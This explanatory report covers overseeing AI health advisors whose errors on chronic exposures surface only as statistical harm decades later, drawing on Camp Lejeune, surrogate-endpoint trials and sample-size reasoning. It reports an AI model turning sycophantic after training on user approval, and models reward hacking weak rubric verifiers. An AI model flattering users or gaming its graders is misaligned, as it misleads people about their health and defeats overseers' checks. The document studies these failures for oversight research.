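# Overseeing AI advisors whose mistakes surface only as statistical harm decades later

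## Advice about long-term exposures and how AI advisors learn to give it

An AI advisor is an AI system whose output guides what a person or an agency does. People sometimes ask such systems about chronic exposure, which is repeated or continuous contact with a substance, food, drug or source of radiation over years. They might ask whether a non-stick pan is safe for daily cooking, or whether a vitamin is safe to take for life. Overseeing an AI advisor means checking its answers and correcting the system where they are wrong. This is easier with most advice, because bad advice soon leads to a bad result that somebody notices. Wrong advice about a chronic exposure slightly raises the rate of disease in a population decades later, and nobody can tell which of the sick people the advice harmed.

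Suppose a man who restores motorcycles in his garage asks a chatbot whether he can safely clean parts with a solvent every day for years. The chatbot tells him to open the door and wear gloves, and says he need not worry about lasting harm at this level of use. The practical tips are sound, but the reassurance is wrong. Chatbots do make roughly this kind of mistake. *Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Cosmetic Chemistry* (2026) reports broadly sensible general advice on skincare alongside plausible-sounding but false numbers and chemical data. The man follows the advice, feels fine, and perhaps presses the thumbs-up button. If he develops Parkinson's disease at sixty, neither he nor his neurologist can tell whether the solvent caused it, and nobody will look for a chat from thirty years earlier.

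Suppose a mother asks the same chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and it gives a figure several times too high. The child is sick that night. A hospital finds the drug in the child's blood, and the mother still has the conversation on her phone. This one case is enough for the company to learn of the error within days and test for it from then on.

People now routinely ask chatbots about health. In June 2026, 34% of US adults said they use them for at least one of eight health reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). A fair number of these questions, though not most, concern chronic exposure. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and found that roughly one in 25 involved advice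 on healthy eating, supplements and food safety. Regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency also use AI on such questions, in its case to reduce the work of assessing chemicals, according to Watford's *AI tools used in EPA's Systematic Review Process*.

### Why the harm sends no signal back

Researchers have measured disease rates in a case similar to the garage one, at Marine Corps Base Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, where solvents leaked into the wells from about 1953. The main solvent was trichloroethylene, an industrial degreaser, and in the worst decade its typical level in the water was more than 70 times the US limit. *Risk of Parkinson Disease Among Service Members* (Goldman, Weaver and colleagues, 2023) compared veterans who had lived there between 1975 and 1985 with veterans of Camp Pendleton, a Californian base with clean water. Of the 84,824 Lejeune veterans with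 usable health records, 279 (0.33%) had Parkinson's disease, as did 151 (0.21%) of the 73,298 from Pendleton.

Latency is the time between an exposure and the disease it causes. Lejeune veterans with Parkinson's were diagnosed on average 34 years after they moved to the base. Most of the veterans had arrived at about 20 and were only about 60 when the researchers stopped counting, so more cases will come. AI companies replace their models much faster. OpenAI released one version of its free ChatGPT model in March 2026 and a better one in May, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). If the effects of the March version's advice took as long to appear as Parkinson's did at Lejeune, they would appear around 2060.

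The effect is also small. The excess risk, which is the disease risk of exposed people minus the risk they would have had without the exposure, is about 12 cases in 10,000 people. The same finding looks much larger as a relative risk, which is the disease risk of exposed people divided by that of comparable unexposed people. After adjusting for age, sex, race and ethnicity, Goldman and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.70, which for a disease this rare is close to the relative risk. The exposed veterans' risk was therefore about 70% higher, but more than 99.6% of them had no diagnosis. A doctor with a few hundred of them as patients would have noticed nothing, because only a very large comparison can detect such a difference.

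Parkinson's disease also has other causes. The 151 Pendleton veterans fell ill without exposure to the contaminated water. At Pendleton's rate, the Lejeune group would have had about 175 cases instead of 279. The water may therefore have caused about a hundred of the Lejeune cases, but no medical test can identify which ones.

Even this comparison of 158,000 people, four decades after the exposure, leaves it unclear whether the added risk of Parkinson's was nearer 30% or 70%. In January 2017 the US government made Parkinson's a condition for which Lejeune veterans could claim benefits, which gave them, but not Pendleton veterans, a reason to get a diagnosis on record. When the researchers counted only cases found before that date, the odds ratio fell to 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.64. An overseer trying to grade one chatbot's advice on solvents by its results would have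 far less data than this study.

### How an AI advisor learns what to answer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of stages in building a chatbot. The company starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. That collection might include toxicology papers, safety sheets, manufacturers' brochures and forum posts about solvents. The model can learn about health outcomes only at this stage, and only second-hand, from what researchers wrote about past exposures, if anyone studied them. The company then fine-tunes the model to imitate ideal responses written by humans or earlier models.

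In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, raters compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and training then favours responses like the preferred ones. Since people cannot read every response that training produces, developers usually fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' judgments. In the common form, it gives each response a score that forecasts how much a rater would like it. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's, so equal scores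 give 50% and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%.

For medicine and science, many developers now add a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a grader scores an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward is calculated. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. A language model acting as verifier marks whether each criterion holds, yes or no. The reward is the total weight of the good criteria the answer meets and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, using absolute values throughout, so it lies between 0 and 1.

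Imagine a rubric for the garage question:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises ventilation | 5 |
| Advises gloves | 3 |
| Refers the user to the product's safety sheet | 2 |
| Raises unfounded fears of brain disease | −5 |

An answer that covers ventilation and gloves but omits the safety sheet and any mention of the brain scores (5 + 3 + 5)/15, or 0.87. An answer that covers all three precautions and also warns of Parkinson's disease scores (5 + 3 + 2)/15, or 0.67, if the verifier marks the warning as unfounded. Training will then make the model less likely to give the warning, even if it is correct.

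The criteria come from different sources. OpenAI has had physicians review more than 700,000 example responses, and turns their feedback into rubrics that measure whether answers are accurate, safe and suitably cautious. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) replaces question-by-question rubrics with general ones that developers can reuse as a training reward across health topics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model drafts 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The list is then used directly in training.

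Before release, the company runs test questions, trials by in-house experts, and a small rollout in which it watches thumbs-up rates and usage. None of these steps shows whether people who followed the advice stayed well. Anderson and colleagues make a related complaint about advice on relationships and life decisions, where success is whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn. They want developers to measure delayed results such as regret or progress towards a goal. That might well work for outcomes that appear within weeks or months, but it does little for harm that takes 34 years to appear. The Copilot researchers list the same gap among the limits of their data: "we observe queries but not outcomes".

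### What an overseer can grade

Outcome-based oversight grades an AI system by what happened after someone acted on its output. Process-based oversight grades the system by the quality of its reasoning and its use of evidence, whatever happened afterwards. The contrast owes much to Ought (2022), a research organisation that argued for supervising process because outcome data on long-range questions is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. Machine learning would otherwise get good at predicting consequences over 30 minutes and stay poor at predicting them over 30 years. (Ought draws the line a little differently, and counts a system tuned to win high user ratings as outcome-based. A rating is a result of a sort. It is not a health outcome, and for chronic exposures that difference matters more than the label.)

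Ought's worked example is the question of whether iron pills will help or hurt someone, and an overseer can inspect every step of answering it the same afternoon. The first step is to specify the question: what kind of iron, for whom, and for what benefit. The next is to search for candidate studies and check whether each one addresses the question, has subjects who resemble the person asking, is a randomised trial or a pooled analysis of such trials, and has a tolerable risk of bias. Studies that fail drop out, and the answer summarises any that remain. If none remain, the question has to be loosened and the search run again.

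There are two reasons for caution about process-based advisors. First, Ought itself concedes that in fields such as computer vision, systems trained end to end on results overtook those built from understandable steps, so a process-based advisor may be the weaker one wherever results are available. Second, an advisor that reasons well will still reach a wrong answer if the literature it relies on lacks the crucial study.

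Medicine has long used surrogate endpoints as a compromise between waiting for the outcome and judging the reasoning. The true endpoint is the outcome that matters in itself, such as death or cancer, and a surrogate is an earlier or easier measurement used in its place. In the solvent case, the true endpoint would be Parkinson's disease, and a candidate surrogate would be one of the complaints that often come before it. Goldman and colleagues looked for these too, and found more tremor and anxiety on record among Lejeune veterans who did not have the disease. Such signs appear sooner, but many people with a tremor never develop Parkinson's, and a surrogate is useful only to the extent that it is linked to the true endpoint. The signals that train an AI advisor are even further removed from that endpoint, because a rater's approval measures the text of the answer, not anyone's health.

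### Slanted advice and shared error

An advisor trained on approval can go wrong in two ways that call for different checks.

Slanted advice leans towards what the rater wants to hear. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced the change in part to a new reward signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's standard tests looked good, and users in the small rollout liked the model. A few expert testers felt that something was off, but the company released it anyway. Because flattery is visible in the text, OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Misplaced reassurance about a solvent reads like ordinary good advice, and the man in the garage has good reason to rate it highly because he would rather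 not buy a new cleaning system. Approval figures would hardly reveal the problem, since 95% of those who use chatbots for health in the Pew Research Center survey found the information at least somewhat helpful.

The rater can also be software. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions with a weak verifier and tracked the rubric points that the model had newly learned to earn. The share of these points that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

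A shared error is one that both the advisor and its graders make, so grading cannot catch it. A large American trial of vitamin E shows how reasonable such an error can be. The trial gave men vitamin E, selenium, both or a placebo to see whether the supplements prevented prostate cancer. By October 2008, according to the figures in *Selenium and Prostate Cancer Prevention*, 473 of 8,737 men on vitamin E had developed the disease, against 416 of 8,696 on placebo, a gap that chance could explain. A physician grading answers in 2009 would have had good reason to pass one that called vitamin E harmless to the prostate. The men had stopped taking the pills by then, but the researchers kept counting new cases. By July 2011 the totals were 620 and 529, a statistically significant difference of about ten additional cancers per thousand men.

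The 2009 advisor could have made that mistake without sycophancy, because the advisor, its training text and its grader would all have drawn on the same evidence, which was still incomplete. The method in *Rubrics as Rewards* can produce the same fault more directly, since a mistake in the reference answer can pass into the rubric and from there into the model. Mahmoud and colleagues are careful to treat their panel of three leading models as a stronger reference but "not ground truth".

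An overseer can test for slanted advice without knowing the right answer. The overseer asks the solvent question twice, once as a user who hopes to carry on and once as a user looking for a reason to stop. If the verdict on safety changes with what the user wants to hear, the advice is slanted. This test misses errors that the advisor shares with its graders, because both versions of the question get the same wrong answer. Adding graders that learned from the same sources won't catch these errors either. To find them, an overseer needs evidence that neither the advisor nor its graders have already learned from.

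## The statistics of harm that no single case reveals

The later health of the people who took the advice would be evidence of this kind. A hypothetical case shows how much of this evidence an overseer would need. A million people ask an AI advisor whether they can safely eat a certain preservative every day. The advisor says yes, and they eat it for decades, but the answer is slightly wrong. The preservative raises the share of them who develop a particular cancer during their lives from 4.0% to 4.2%.

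The group therefore has 42,000 cancers instead of 40,000. The 2,000 extra cases amount to an excess risk of 0.2 percentage points, or one person in 500, and a relative risk of 1.05.

### Why nobody can pick out the 2,000

A doctor who examines one of the 42,000 patients can see the cancer and learn that the patient ate the preservative, but cannot observe what would have happened to that patient without it. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) describes this as the normal situation in medicine, because each person receives only one of the two treatments being compared and the outcome under the other cannot be observed. Höfler gives a shooting as an exception, because an investigator can match the bullet in the body to a particular gun.

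Cancers rarely contain anything like that bullet. Scientists have studied the effects of radiation for more than a century, yet *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population After a Nuclear Accident* (Vanmarcke, 2016) gives the lack of any biological marker for radiation-induced cancer as one reason nobody can attribute a particular case to a low dose. *Using a Thought Experiment to Clarify a Radiobiological Controversy* (Shrader-Frechette, 2001) applies the term "statistical casualties" to people whose early deaths scientists infer from a curve relating dose to harm. The 2,000 preservative cases are casualties in the same sense.

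Anyone can calculate that the extra cases make up 2,000/42,000, or about 4.8%, of all the cancers in the group. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) shows that we cannot infer from this a 4.8% chance that the preservative was to blame for each patient's cancer. The preservative harmed some patients by bringing forward, perhaps by ten years, a cancer they would have developed anyway. These patients are not among the 2,000, because they would have counted as cases with or without the preservative.

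Greenland and Robins therefore distinguish the excess fraction from the etiologic fraction. The excess fraction, here 4.8%, is the share of cases that would not have occurred within the period without the exposure. The etiologic fraction is the share of cases in which the exposure played any causal part, including cases it merely hastened. Only the etiologic fraction is the probability that the exposure contributed to a randomly chosen patient's disease.

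Greenland and Robins give the example of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, the soldiers develop 24 cases of leukaemia, six of them in the last five years. Without the test, there would have been 18 cases in the same period. The radiation may have brought every case forward by five years. It then contributed to all 24 cases, an etiologic fraction of 100%, but only the six late cases would have fallen outside the 20 years without it, an excess fraction of 25%. Alternatively, the radiation may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18, in which case both fractions are 25%. The case counts are the same either way, and "larger numbers would do nothing to resolve this dilemma", they write. Resolving it requires knowledge of how the exposure produces the disease.

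If the preservative never prevents a cancer, 4.8% is thus only a minimum, and the true probability could in principle be as high as 100%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, applies the same reasoning to lawsuits. If the relative risk is above 2 and the plaintiff is typical of the people studied, the exposure more probably than not caused the disease. If the relative risk is below 2, as with the preservative's 1.05, population figures alone would neither prove nor refute a patient's claim.

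An overseer can partly get around this difficulty by measuring lost time as well as counting cases. Greenland and Robins point out that researchers with a good comparison group can estimate the average number of healthy years lost to an exposure without knowing how it works. If advice makes many cancers occur earlier but adds few new ones, that average would describe the damage far better than the figure of 2,000.

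### How many people a comparison needs

Finding out whether the advice did any harm requires comparing people who followed it with similar people who did not. The number of cases in the two groups will differ by chance alone, so the groups have to be large enough for a real difference to stand out.

Researchers first decide how often they are willing to be wrong. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets out the usual choices. A significance level of 5% means that, if there is no real difference, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. Statistical power of 80% means that, if there is a real difference of the assumed size, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of people needed in each group is then

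n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For risks of 0.040 and 0.042, this is 7.84 × 0.0786 / 0.000004, or about 154,000 people per group.

We would expect about 6,160 cancers among 154,000 people who avoid the preservative and about 6,468 among 154,000 who eat it. The expected gap is 308 cases, and chance typically shifts it by about 110 in either direction. The expected gap is therefore 2.8 times the typical chance shift, which is the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula.

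Even a study with 10,000 people in each group, large by most standards, would be close to useless here. The expected number of cancers is 420 among people who followed the bad advice and 400 among the others, and chance typically shifts that gap by 28. Such a study would detect the harm only about 11% of the time. In nearly a quarter of such studies, the group that followed the bad advice would have fewer cancers.

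If the preservative raised the risk only to 4.1%, the required sample would grow to about 609,000 people per group. As Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) note in *Statistical primer*, halving the effect quadruples the required sample. This inverse-square rule holds because the gap in case counts grows in proportion to the number of people, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. The required sample also quadruples if half the people ignore the advice, since that halves the average excess.

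*Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) shows how measuring an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people. If 500 people were enough to measure the effect of 1,000 millisieverts of radiation, and risk were proportional to dose, then 100 millisieverts would require 50,000 people and 10 millisieverts about 5 million. An abdominal CT scan gives a child's stomach about 25 millisieverts.

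Rarer diseases also require larger studies. If the preservative raised the risk of a rarer cancer from 0.40% to 0.42%, the relative risk would still be 1.05, but detecting the increase would take about 1.6 million people in each group. Vanmarcke cites a United Nations estimate that detecting a 5% relative increase in all cancers combined takes two perfectly matched populations of 100,000. Specific cancers require far larger populations. Real populations are never perfectly matched, so all these figures are too low.

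### What one person's outcome is worth as a training signal

If a developer could wait and use each person's eventual health as the reward in reinforcement learning, how much would the model learn from one person?

Information theory gives a way to measure this. Evidence carries one nat of information in favour of a claim if it multiplies the odds of that claim by e, about 2.72. An overseer who began with even odds that the advice was harmful would put the probability at 73% after one nat.

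Each person who ate the preservative supplies one of two results. A cancer is 1.05 times as likely if the advice is harmful as if it is harmless, because 4.2/4.0 is 1.05. It therefore adds ln(1.05), or about 0.049 nats, to the case for harm. Staying free of the cancer is very slightly less likely if the advice is harmful (95.8% against 96.0%), and so subtracts about 0.002 nats. If the advice really is harmful, the average over both results is

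0.042 × ln(0.042/0.040) + 0.958 × ln(0.958/0.960) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats

The two terms almost cancel. One person's lifetime contributes about a twenty-thousandth of a nat of evidence, so a single nat takes about 19,500 people. Moving from even odds to 95% confidence takes about 2.9 nats, or roughly 57,000 people. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the overseer already knows that the risk without the preservative is exactly 4.0%. The study with 154,000 people per group has to measure that risk as well, which is one reason it is so much larger.

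A rater's judgment is far more informative, but about which answer raters prefer rather than about health. If raters choose the more popular of two answers 73% of the time, each comparison carries about 0.46 nats of information about their preference. Ten comparisons, which a rater might finish in a morning, would supply as much information about popularity as 90,000 lifetimes would about cancer. Simply adding health outcomes to the reward would therefore change very little, because the approval signal would swamp them.

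The 4.0% and 4.2% are also lifetime risks, so the count is incomplete while many of the people are still alive. Vanmarcke notes that 45% of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors whom researchers were following were still living in December 2000, more than 55 years after the bombings. AI companies replace their models so quickly that no developer will still be training the model that recommended the preservative when the preservative's users develop cancer. The results could help correct a successor that gives the same advice, but they would come too late for people who had already followed it.

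### Questions that science can state but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called this kind of problem trans-scientific. Trans-scientific questions are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but are nevertheless "unanswerable by science". Some of his examples concern human behaviour or matters of value. The effect of very low doses of radiation is also trans-scientific, but only because the experiment needed to measure it would be impossibly large.

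At the time, the bodies that set radiation standards considered about 170 millirems (1.7 millisieverts) a year acceptable for the public. High-dose experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays, roughly 30,000 millirems, double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the rate by half a per cent. Weinberg reports that confirming this increase directly at the 95% confidence level would take 8 billion mice. At the 60% level it would take 195 million, but 40% of experiments where no effect existed would then give a false positive.

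Weinberg does not show how he obtained these numbers, but they are consistent with each other. The first is 41 times the second, and the standard formula gives a ratio of about 42 if the test looks only for an increase in mutations and the experimenters accept a 50% chance of missing a real one. If he used that method, 8 billion is a low estimate, and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase would require about 18 billion mice. Weinberg also says that an experiment with a dose about 30 times higher, 5,000 millirems, would still need about 10 million mice. The inverse-square rule gives a similar figure, just under 9 million. These experiments would settle the question only for mice, and he warns of serious difficulties in applying such results to people.

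He adds that no finite experiment can prove something completely harmless. If researchers studied 8 billion mice and found nothing, they could conclude only that any effect was probably below a certain size. Gan notes that a result short of statistical significance can mean either that there is no effect or that the study missed it, and that researchers cannot tell which from the statistics alone. An AI advisor can easily say that "studies have found no evidence of harm", and this is often true. It would probably be the conclusion about the preservative after a study of 10,000 people per group. An overseer should want the advisor to add how large a harm the studies could have detected.

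A fair objection to Weinberg is that his boundary depends on time and money and can therefore move. He accepts this, saying that scientists could in principle answer such questions with enough of both. Evidence on radiation has improved considerably. By 2003 Brenner and colleagues reported good evidence of increased cancer risk in people from single doses of roughly 10 to 50 millisieverts, and from 50 to 100 millisieverts spread over time. In *Expert panel on monitoring radiation doses from recurrent medical diagnostic procedures* (2025), the epidemiologist Martha Linet expects recent and continuing studies to reduce the need to extrapolate from higher doses.

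Still, under the inverse-square rule, each further step down in dose requires a much larger study than the last. Brenner and colleagues doubted that anyone would directly measure risks at doses much lower than these, and turned to the physics of how radiation damages cells. The epidemiologist Richard Doll, in *Hazards of ionising radiation* (1995), considered whether the body might repair most of the damage from tiny doses, and concluded that this was something "observations on humans are unable to decide".

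Weinberg thought that scientists' one essential duty in such cases was to make clear where science ends. He complained that neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation was quite willing to call the question unresolvable. An overseer can hold an AI advisor to the same standard immediately. The overseer can check whether the advisor acknowledges that existing studies were too small to tell whether the preservative causes cancer, without knowing whether it does.

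### Whether a very large number of users solves the problem

Popular chatbots have far more users than any medical study has had participants, so if a company could count the cancers among them, it could tell the harm from chance. Suppose ten million users eat the preservative and ten million similar people avoid it. The first group would have 20,000 more cancers, a gap that chance would typically shift by only about 890. Hickey and colleagues likewise say that statistical power is little concern in very large medical registries.

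With enough users, a company could even check many pieces of advice at once. If it tested a thousand harmless recommendations at the 5% level, about 50 would look harmful or protective by chance. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to use a stricter significance level when planning many comparisons. Dividing the 5% by a thousand raises the number of people needed per group for the preservative from 154,000 to about 470,000. A company with tens of millions of users could reach that number, at least for common questions.

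The objection holds for random error but not for latency. If the preservative takes 15 years to cause its first extra cancer, no excess will appear before then, whether it has ten users or ten million.

Large samples do not remove confounding either. People who ask a chatbot about preservatives may differ from people who don't, for example in how much they smoke. Suppose smoking doubles the risk of this cancer, and 15.5% of those who ask smoke, against 10% of everyone else. That difference alone would produce risks of 4.2% and 4.0%, even if the preservative were harmless. With ten million people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the excess would run from about 0.18 to 0.22 percentage points, so the company would have a very precise estimate of a difference caused by smoking. If the people who asked were instead unusually healthy, confounding could hide a real harm completely.

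The study of Camp Lejeune veterans faced a similar problem once the offer of benefits gave veterans an extra reason to get a diagnosis. Recruiting more of them would not have removed that problem. Larger samples can also introduce new problems. Shrader-Frechette notes that the chance of exposure to other toxic substances rises as researchers widen the population they study.

The company also needs to find people who did not follow the advice, which may be hard. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer creates no comparison group among its own users. A rival's users may have received the same wrong advice, because models trained on similar text can share errors. The substance may also be so common that almost everyone is exposed to it. Vanmarcke describes this problem for radiation in Belgium, where the average man's lifetime dose rose from about 110 millisieverts in 1895 to 354 in 2006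 as medical imaging spread and people lived longer. He asks how a study could detect the effect of a few tens of millisieverts in people who already receive hundreds. It would be similarly hard to detect the effect of a preservative that is in most bread and sausages.

A company could avoid both the bias and the missing comparison group by randomly choosing which users receive a reassuring answer and which receive a cautious one. Where the evidence is unsettled, this might be as defensible as an ordinary medical trial, if the users had agreed to take part. Chat logs do not record who developed cancer, so the company would also need access to the users' medical records for decades, and it would not have a result until a generation after it gave the advice.

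## Clinical trials that tested short-term markers against death and disease

A company that gave some users a reassuring answer and others a cautious one would have to wait decades to count the cancers, but it could compare blood tests within months. Medical researchers routinely use short-term markers like these, called surrogate endpoints, in place of the disease itself. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, an osteoporosis trial that counts broken bones typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, often for three to five years or more, while one that measures bone density might need 500 to 1,000 people and less than 18 months. An overseer could similarly test the blood of a sample of users a few months after they took an AI advisor's advice, and reward the advisor when a surrogate endpoint improved.

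This would train the advisor well only if advice that improves the marker (the surrogate measurement) also improves health. Five large trials reported between 1989 and 2008 followed patients long enough to test this. In each, the treatment moved the marker in the direction doctors wanted, but more patients died in the treated group than in the comparison group.

### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

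The body converts beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, to vitamin A. In many population studies, people who ate a lot of beta-carotene or had high levels of it in their blood were less likely to develop lung cancer. A doctor who advised a smoker in 1985 to take it every day would have had respectable evidence.

A Finnish trial known as ATBC tested this. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 to take beta-carotene (20 mg a day), vitamin E, both, or a placebo for five to eight years. Neither the men nor the staff who recorded their cancers knew which treatment each man was taking. The average man had smoked about 20 cigarettes a day for 36 years. After three years, taking beta-carotene had raised its level in the blood 17-fold, according to *Serum phytanic and pristanic acid levels and prostate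 cancer risk*.

The men who took beta-carotene developed more lung cancer than the men who did not. *Effects of alpha-tocopherol and beta-carotene supplements on cancer incidence* (1995) reports 474 cases against 402, or 3.3% of the men against 2.8%, an excess of about one man in 200. Adjusted for time in the trial, the increase was 18% (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%). Deaths from all causes were 8% higher.

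The earlier correlation between high blood levels of beta-carotene and less lung cancer also appeared among the men on placebo in the trial. The quarter with the most beta-carotene in their blood at the start had 43.1 lung cancers per 10,000 person-years, 19% fewer than the 53.3 in the quarter with the least. An overseer who used this blood test to grade advice to take the capsules would have expected lung cancer to fall by at least 19%, since the capsules raised levels far more than diet does. Instead, lung cancer rose by a similar percentage among the men given the capsules.

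The ATBC investigators at first thought that beta-carotene was unlikely to have caused harm and that the result might well be due to chance. They knew of no mechanism by which it could be toxic and no animal study that suggested it was, and a large trial in China had recently found fewer cancer deaths among people who took it with vitamin E and selenium. Their caution was reasonable, because ATBC had about 14,600 men per group and, by the formula used for the preservative, a trial needs about 18,500 for an 80% chance of detecting an excess this size. But if these investigators had graded an AI advisor in 1994, they would probably have given it full marks for telling smokers that the supplement was unlikely to hurt them.

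A second trial, CARET, removed most of the doubt. It gave either beta-carotene (30 mg a day) and a form of vitamin A, or a placebo, to 18,314 people at high risk of lung cancer because they had smoked or worked with asbestos. The National Cancer Institute's *Beta Carotene and Vitamin A Halted in Lung Cancer Prevention Trial* (1996) announced that the researchers had told all participants to stop taking the capsules in January 1996, after an average of four years of treatment. The supplement group had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths than the placebo group. CARET cannot show which ingredient caused the harm, but ATBC had tested beta-carotene on its own.

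Neither trial would have found the harm quickly. In ATBC, the excess of lung cancer appeared only after 18 months and then grew. An overseer who checked the men after six months would have found high blood levels of beta-carotene and some yellowish skin. The harm may also have continued after participants stopped taking the supplements. *The Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial* followed the CARET participants for another six years and found a relative risk of lung cancer of 1.12, but the confidence interval was 0.97 to 1.31, so this could be chance. The increase seemed to be mostly in women. Gary Goodman, one of the researchers, said in Fred Hutch's *Enduring effects of lung-cancer supplement study* (2004) that intervention studies need long follow-up because "there may be future unforeseen outcomes". *Antioxidant and Anti-Tumor Effects of Dietary Vitamins A, C, and E* reports that the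 excess of lung cancer in the Finnish men disappeared over 18 years of further follow-up, but that those who had taken beta-carotene had a 20% higher risk of dying from prostate cancer.

Suppose an AI advisor had recommended the capsules, and its overseer had graded it on users' blood levels of beta-carotene. Almost every user who followed the advice would have counted as a success, because those levels mostly show that people took the capsules. Overseers should be especially wary of markers that measure the recommended substance itself, because such markers respond so quickly and reliably.

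### Heart rhythm, cholesterol and blood sugar

The other three trials tested drugs on markers that seem much closer to the disease.

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives, and *Preliminary report* (1989) gives its first results. The researchers gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs. In 1,727 of them, a drug suppressed the extra beats, and the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to stay on that drug or switch to a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved on the marker, the number of extra beats. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on the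 matching placebos (3.0%). The final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, was 63 deaths among 755 patients against 26 among 743. Researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped that trial early too, partly because of excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

The drug companies already had records of more than 3,000 patients on encainide and flecainide, but *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that those records gave no indication of the danger. This is probably because people with damaged hearts often die anyway, so without a placebo group, a death caused by the drug looks like a death from the disease. If a drug that multiplied the death rate by 2.5 within a year could go unnoticed in such records, a preservative that multiplies the rate of one cancer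 by 1.05 over a lifetime certainly could.

Torcetrapib was a drug for raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which is higher on average in people who have fewer heart attacks. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year on both drugs, patients' HDL was up 72% and their LDL was down 25%. An overseer judging the drug by cholesterol would have considered it a success. The researchers had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The death rate was 58% higher on torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher.

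Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, by 5.4 mmHg on average. Grading the drug on blood pressure as well as cholesterol might have helped in this case, but perhaps only by luck, because the rise does not seem to explain the deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than those whose blood pressure rose less. The investigators also suspected a hormone called aldosterone, or the drug's intended action itself, but did not settle on a cause. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, tested a related drug that also improved cholesterol readings. Over a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo had a major cardiovascular event, so by that measure the drug neither harmed nor helped patients.

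ACCORD is the closest of the three to advice, because it tested a goal that doctors and patients could pursue using any drugs they chose. The marker was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. In *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 10,251 patients with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to aim for an HbA1c below 6.0%, or for the usual 7.0% to 7.9%. The two groups reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients had died in the intensive group and 203 in the other, a death rate about 22% higher in the intensive group, and the researchers ended the intensive treatment.

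The marker was partly informative in ACCORD. Slightly fewer patients in the intensive group had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death (352 against 371), though chance could explain the difference. Nobody has fully explained the extra deaths. Severe episodes of low blood sugar were more common in the intensive group, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that they accounted for few of the deaths.

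An advisor rewarded for every further drop in HbA1c would learn to recommend roughly the treatment that ACCORD's intensive group received. The overseer could stop rewarding drops below the lowest level that trials have shown to be beneficial. The overseer should also count deaths from every cause, because a grader who looked only at heart disease, which ACCORD's treatment was meant to prevent, would have scored the treatment as a small success.

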